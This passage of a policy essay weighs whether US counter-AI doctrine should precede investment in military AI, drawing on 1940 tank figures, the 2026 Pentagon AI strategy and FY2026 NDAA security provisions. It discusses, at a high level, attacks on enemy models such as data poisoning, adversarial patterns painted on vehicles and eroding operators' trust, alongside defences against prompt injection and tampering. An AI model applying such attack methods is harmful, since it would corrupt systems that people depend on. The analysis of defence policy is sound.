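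Other American strategies concentrate on adopting AI. The Department of the Navy approved a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which, despite its title, is a plan for an "AI-first" fleet, according to The Decoder. Grossman and Goldman, one of whom works at the National Security Agency, criticise the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 for focusing on the most powerful models rather than on gaining an advantage over a particular adversary. Their own proposal includes infiltrating an enemy's computing infrastructure, poisoning its data, weakening its models and degrading the services built on them. But they give these methods only a few lines and do not discuss who would authorise them.

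Britain and NATO also have AI strategies. The Forge describes Britain's as focused on building the country's own AI industry, and Kunertova writes that NATO's encourages members to anticipate risks from adversaries' AI. Neither description mentions plans to attack enemy models. Secret plans may exist in all three cases, as the board's withheld recommendation suggests.

### What a doctrine would have to settle

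Gathering intelligence is probably the hardest problem. General knowledge of Chinese AI is enough to choose a data centre to attack, but not to design an adversarial patch. A planner designing a patch would want to know which public model the developers started from, what pictures they added, how often they retrain and what confidence score makes the weapon fire. Captured drones could supply some of this information. Kunertova advises NATO to keep its own sensitive models opaque to adversaries, and a competent enemy will do the same.

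A doctrine should also help commanders choose among targets, because attacks on different parts of the pipeline suit different situations.

| Target | What the attacker has to know | When the effect begins | How the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Type of sensor and where it will look | At once | Use another sensor |
| Training data | What the enemy collects and when it trains | Possibly months later | Remove the data and retrain |
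| Model in use | Its weights, or a similar model | At once | Retrain |
| Data centre | Its role and where the copies are | At once | Move to other machines |
| Operators' trust | How users react to errors | After errors they notice | Show that the system works again |

Data poisoning takes too long to help a battalion that needs to cross a bridge tomorrow. Undermining the enemy's trust in an AI system has an unusual advantage, since a few conspicuous errors might persuade them to switch it off even if it is right most of the time. But the enemy has to notice those errors, whereas a pattern that hides a target from the system works best if the errors go unnoticed.

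Authority to act has to keep pace with the enemy's retraining. Suppose an enemy replaces the model in its drones every 30 days on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that the model is still the same after *t* days is

P = e<sup>−t/30</sup>

If approval for a countermeasure takes 14 days, there is a 63% chance that the adversary still uses the model the countermeasure was designed against. If approval takes 60 days, the chance falls to 14%. The countermeasure may still work on the new model, but the planner can't count on it. A sensible rule would let local commanders approve patterns that only hide their vehicles, since these add hardly any risk for civilians. Anything that could redirect a weapon's fire should require approval from a higher headquarters and review by a lawyer.

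Counter-AI units would also need to coordinate with electronic and cyber units, because their operations can help or hinder one another. A jammer that cuts a drone's video link stops the operator from correcting a deceived model, but it also prevents friendly forces from intercepting the video to learn whether the deception worked. Bombing an AI training centre wastes months of a cyber unit's work if the unit has just poisoned the data there. Patterns designed to deceive enemy models may also confuse friendly drones, particularly if both sides started from the same public models. American forces already keep a list of radio frequencies that their own jammers must avoid. A counter-AI equivalent could list the patterns and decoys in use so that allies can test their models against them.

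To assess the effect of a countermeasure, an army could run a crude experiment. The Mosquitoes over Germany in 1943 were an accidental control group, but an army could create one on purpose by painting half of its supply trucks, chosen at random. If drones hit unpainted trucks on 20% of trips and painted ones on 10%, a standard calculation gives about 200 trips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

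7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1² = 196

The number 7.84 depends on how certain the army wants to be. The army would lose about 60 trucks during the comparison, and the enemy might retrain its model before the comparison was finished. But an army that is losing trucks anyway would give up little extra to get the information, and without it the army may keep painting trucks for no benefit.

How well a force can protect its own AI depends on how widely it shares what it learns from developing attacks. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises American forces to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Engineers may therefore be unable to repair a deceived model during a battle and would have to prepare it beforehand, which they can do only if they know about the attack. Göring kept chaff secret, which left German radar engineers without a defence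 against it, but telling every AI developer about a new method of attack would soon reveal it to the enemy. The Defense Science Board's independent official could make sharing harder by separating attackers from developers. The Cipher Brief article already criticises a similar division between AI and security teams. To remedy this, the board proposes a shared community like the one the Pentagon has for stealth, in which specialists in hiding aircraft and specialists in detecting them work on both sides of the problem.

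## Whether doctrine should come before investment in AI weapons

American forces are buying AI weapons without a published doctrine for countering an enemy's AI weapons, and it isn't clear that this order is wrong. Chuck de Caro wants doctrine to come before equipment. Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, then director of the U.S. Army's Office of Business Transformation, suggested in 2018 that the Army think about countering AI while building its own. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes fast adoption.

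### French tanks in 1940

In Blaze Media, de Caro tells the defence secretary that a new rifle with a good sight is useless to soldiers who do not understand fire and manoeuvre. He writes that when France fell in 1940, the French and British had 1,000 more tanks than the Germans but lost because German doctrine, Blitzkrieg, was far better.

The tank figure holds up. The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser gives these numbers in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*:

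| Country | Tanks, May 1940 |
|---|---|
| France | 3,254 |
| Britain | 640 |
| Belgium | 270 |
| Netherlands | 40 |
| All four Allies | 4,204 |
| Germany | 2,439 |

Only about 310 of the British tanks had reached France when the Germans attacked on 10 May. These and the French tanks totaled 3,564, which was 1,125 more than Germany had. If every Allied tank is counted, the lead was 1,765.

De Caro also calls this a technological advantage, which is only partly true. About 60% of the German tanks were light Panzer I and II models, and many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. But many French tanks had no radio, and in most of them one man had to command the vehicle as well as load and fire the gun. German crews could coordinate on the move partly because they had better equipment for it.

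Historians disagree about how much doctrine explains Germany's victory over France in 1940. Frieser argues that Germany had no Blitzkrieg doctrine at the time and that people read one into the victory afterwards. He credits much of the victory to a risky plan and to commanders such as Heinz Guderian, who pushed ahead against orders. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, puts more weight on intelligence, because the Allies sent their best mobile forces into Belgium and recognised too late that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes.

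Robert Doughty comes closest to de Caro's view. In *The Seeds of Disaster*, he blames the French doctrine of "methodical battle", which tied tanks and infantry to a timetable set by higher headquarters and left them slow to react. But this example weakens the case for putting doctrine first, because the French had written and taught their doctrine well before they bought most of their modern tanks.

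The Germans also started with doctrine. They published their main field manual in 1933, when the Treaty of Versailles still barred them from having tanks and their soldiers trained with dummies mounted on cars. Then they bought tanks, used them in Poland in 1939, and reorganised their weaker mechanised divisions over the following winter. So 1940 is decent evidence that a good doctrine can beat more tanks. It is little help in deciding whether doctrine should come before investment, because both armies began with doctrine and the one that had tested and corrected its methods won.

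### Cardon's question

At a conference on unmanned vehicles in February 2018, Cardon asked, "Do we need a counter-AI strategy?" According to Army Times, he told reporters afterwards that it would be naive to think nobody would counter what the Army built, and that the Army should consider countermeasures during development, "not as an afterthought". He mentioned research in which changing a few pixels stopped software from identifying a picture.

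His example of military AI was active protection, a system that detects a rocket or missile flying at a vehicle and knocks it down. Suppose an enemy fires a rocket from 150 metres away and it flies at 300 metres a second. The system then has

150 ÷ 300 = 0.5 seconds

to react. No crew can check in half a second whether the detection is genuine. Cardon thought AI might later trace a shot back to its source and aim a weapon there automatically, in which case a false detection could get someone killed. A training course or a manual can't fix this once the vehicle is in service. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the system does when its sensors disagree, which is a strong argument for considering countermeasures during design.

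Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the National Defense University, reach a similar conclusion for doctrine in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), they want doctrine and technology to develop at the same pace, and they ask military planners to address manipulated data and the exploitation of algorithms. They also warn that competition with other countries makes institutions less tolerant of careful evaluation. If they are right, a military that plans to develop doctrine and technology together could easily end up buying the technology before evaluating it.

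### The case for speed

Fast adoption has been official American policy since 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, describes military AI in the strategy as a race in which "speed wins". It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using models that sometimes misbehave.

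The reasoning depends on how quickly each side learns. The Pentagon wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days and keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". It also wants AI companies' newest models available to its forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink likewise tells every leader to "dismantle barriers".

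*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, makes the argument more carefully. China can direct civilian AI into military use through state projects and competitions. The Pentagon has to spread AI through many separate organisations without such central control, so it starts with a few demonstration projects and makes others copy them. FPRI thinks the United States could plausibly overtake China this way by learning faster and discarding failures sooner, though it also sees risks in carrying out the plan.

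Frequent replacement would also weaken countermeasures that an enemy has tuned to one model, though patterns designed against several models can still fool an unfamiliar one. If American forces adopt a commercial language model up to 30 days after its release, an opponent can experiment on the public version in the meantime. This would give the opponent some useful knowledge of the military version, though its safeguards may differ.

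The Army licenses its Maven targeting system from the company Palantir. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* says this arrangement discourages the military from building the expertise to understand the system's risks. Experts have also warned that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit.

### What the strategy says about security

The strategy's public text contains little about protecting AI from an enemy. It calls for "rapid and secure" development of AI agents and for technical standards for secure data centres, and it requires officials to follow security guidelines when they release data. None of its seven flagship projects is specifically about defending models against deception or poisoning. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. A classified annex may contain more.

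Of the seven projects, Swarm Forge comes closest to counter-AI. It will pair combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting "with and against" AI-enabled forces. Another project, Ender's Foundry, will use simulations to stay ahead of adversaries who have AI.

The strategy also requires each military service and combatant command to appoint someone responsible for the "co-evolution" of AI and warfighting concepts. As written, then, it has doctrine develop alongside investment, which is closer to Cardon's position than its slogans suggest. But it measures success by how fast forces adopt AI and what difference that makes to missions, and an officer judged on those measures has little reason to stop for a security test.

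Some supporters of faster adoption want more testing. McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer writing in Stars and Stripes, asks for specialised red teams to test AI systems against enemy interference before the systems are used in combat. He worries that operators will work around tools they don't trust, in which case the Pentagon would have gained nothing by buying them quickly.

Testing takes time. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and a thorough security test takes 45. If the force waits for the result, the model it runs is always at least 45 days old. If it deploys each model immediately and tests it in use, it relies on an untested model 75% of the time (45 ÷ 60). It could instead spend ten days testing for the worst faults, then deploy the model and finish testing afterwards. That would be a reasonable compromise for a model that summarises reports, but much harder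 to defend for one that selects targets.

### Guesswork and repairs

De Caro ends his article with a line from the Italian air power theorist Giulio Douhet, who wrote that victory favours those who anticipate changes in war. Douhet foresaw that aircraft would matter, but he also predicted that bombing cities would quickly break a country's will to fight, and the bombing of Britain and Germany failed to do so. He made that prediction before anyone had a bomber force that could test it.

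Someone writing counter-AI doctrine today has a similar problem. DARPA started its field tests because nobody had shown how such attacks work in operational settings. The writer could recommend putting adversarial patterns on vehicles, but would not know from what distance the patterns work against a Chinese drone or how many weeks they last. The Joint Chiefs also allow up to five years for revising a manual. In that time, an enemy that updated its models monthly would produce about 60 versions.

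In a footnote to *Foundations of Future Defense* in 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended that technology inform military concepts as much as concepts drive technology. For a doctrine, this probably means putting the principles in the manual and the patterns, decoys and test results in a supplement that units can update every few weeks.

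But some parts of a doctrine need no equipment. An army can decide today who may authorise a countermeasure, which cases need a lawyer and who has to warn friendly units. The British had working chaff for more than a year without settling who could order its use.

The usual reply to the charge of guesswork is that buying equipment without knowing its weaknesses leads to expensive repairs. Jason Matheny, founding director of CSET, made this argument in C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). He compared AI to computer systems from the 1980s and earlier, whose owners were still fixing built-in weaknesses decades later, and warned that retrofitting AI could cost billions of dollars.

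How expensive the repair is depends on the weakness. If a drone's model mistakes striped trucks for background, engineers can retrain it once and copy the new weights to 10,000 drones at almost no extra cost. If the drone needs a thermal camera, somebody has to fit one to every aircraft. Suppose the camera adds $200 to the price of a new drone, while fitting it later costs $600. For 10,000 drones that is $2 million now or $6 million later, so buying it at the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is greater than

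2 ÷ 6 = 33%

This favours early planning for an armoured vehicle that will serve for 20 years, since the enemy has plenty of time to find the weakness. Early planning matters less for a small attack drone that flies once, because the army can put the camera in the next batch. Some omissions, such as a missing record of where the training data came from, may be impossible to repair.

Speed first therefore makes most sense for cheap drones and least for long-lived vehicles and command systems.

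### How much money goes to security

Matheny also estimated in 2019 that less than 1% of funding for AI research and development went to AI security. He had just run IARPA, the agency behind the TrojAI backdoor programme, so he was in a good position to know. But the article does not explain how he arrived at the figure, or whether it covers government money, private money or both. The figure of "around 1%" that a colleague gives in The Cipher Brief's *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity* is a repeat of Matheny's estimate.

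The commission, of which Matheny was a member, estimated that the Pentagon was spending about $1.5 billion a year on core AI research in 2021, but warned that the margin of error was large. One per cent of that is $15 million. The commission wanted the total to rise to $8 billion, and 1% of that would be $80 million, so spending on security could grow more than fivefold without its share changing. For comparison, the two known contracts for DARPA's SABER programme total about $7.9 million.

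It is unclear whether the share has risen since 2019, though official interest has. DARPA (2026) gives university researchers access to powerful models and computers through its AI Forge programme, whose three research areas are resistance to adversarial attack, interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and control. But this doesn't show how much of the money goes to resisting attacks. Even with complete budget figures, the answer would depend on what counts as security. For example, a thermal camera protects a drone against painted patterns, but its cost would probably be listed under sensors.

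Matheny's figure also concerns protection, so it doesn't measure how much the United States spends on attacking other countries' AI. Much of that spending is probably secret.

### What Congress has required

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements set by law. Congress put several of these in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy.

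| Section | Requirement | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for all Pentagon AI, and a review of weaknesses | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Common method for assessing AI models | Method by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | Committee on future AI, including adversaries' AI | Report by 31 January 2027 |

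U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) is the section that deals most directly with attacks against models. It requires protection against threats such as prompt injection, tampering, model theft and malicious code hidden in model files. It also requires training so that staff can recognise weaknesses specific to AI. The list of threats is open-ended, but it doesn't mention painted patterns or decoys, and Congress seems to have written it with language models and office software in mind.

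The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* includes data poisoning among the risks that section 1512 must address, but the section's own list omits it. According to *The NDAA*, a legal analysis of the act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), data poisoning does appear in section 1513.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, which makes it a compromise between Matheny's position and Hegseth's. Based on the January strategy, Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed. Lawfare is more optimistic and describes security as an area where Congress and the Pentagon agree, since Hegseth includes AI "employed securely" in his definition of responsible AI.

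The timing of section 1533 is harder to reconcile with the strategy. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days, but it has until January 2028 to assess the major ones it already uses. By then it may have replaced most of them. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the requirement to assess "major" systems also excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year. A targeting tool for 200 officers could therefore be exempt, even though a mistake in it could do far more damage than one in a program that drafts emails for thousands of people.

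Section 1535 comes closest to requesting a plan against enemy AI. It requires a committee of senior officials to study where adversaries' AI is heading and develop ways to counter it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls these "counter-AI strategies" but describes them as a defence against future technology. Much of the committee's work concerns AI more advanced than any that exists, so the committee may say little about the image software in a small drone. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

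In a separate provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the U.S. Congress directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other countries.

Drafts of the next defence act continue to address both safeguards and rapid deployment. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants security standards for AI agents and testing requirements for autonomous weapons. It also asks how the military updates its cyber doctrine after recent operations, and whether it shares the lessons fast enough. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to name a senior official for adversarial AI by March 2027, according to PRIA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

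In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticises both the slow purchase of new technology and the slow and incomplete use of battlefield lessons in training and doctrine.

### Attack and protection on separate timetables

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. De Caro asks when the United States should plan attacks on Chinese AI, while Matheny and most of the provisions in the defence act focus on protecting American AI. Cardon's question about a "counter-AI strategy" sounds like de Caro's, but he accompanied it with a warning about what an enemy might do to the Army's own systems.

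The best time to arrange protection for an AI system is before the buyer signs the contract, because the buyer can still demand a record of the training data, access for red teams and the right to retrain the model without the manufacturer. Afterwards, the manufacturer may refuse or charge a high price. The buyer can make these demands without a finished doctrine. The strategy's requirement for modular systems, with parts that other companies can replace, would also help, although the stated purpose of that requirement is speed.

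The right time to plan attacks on an enemy's AI depends on what the enemy buys. Russia needed camouflage against AI-guided drones once Ukraine had them, however much AI Russia had bought for itself. Even an army with no AI weapons may have to deceive an enemy's. For attacks, it therefore makes little sense to ask whether counter-AI doctrine should come before or after investment in American AI weapons. China's military already has AI that American forces might have to face.

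Some attacks also need earlier planning than others. An army can repaint its trucks within days of seeing a new drone. Poisoning training data has to begin before the enemy trains its model, perhaps years before the weapon appears, and it needs intelligence that takes just as long to gather. De Caro's doctrine-first argument is strongest for these slow methods, because an army that waits for the enemy's weapon to appear will be too late to use them. But these methods also have the least evidence behind them, so for now it would be unwise to do more than collect intelligence, run experiments and settle who may approve an operation.

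Buying AI helps with planning attacks on enemy AI in one respect. An army that owns image-recognition drones can fly them over its own painted trucks to see which patterns hide the trucks, at least from its own models. If a pattern works, the army has also found a weakness in its own drones, which its engineers can start fixing before an enemy exploits it.
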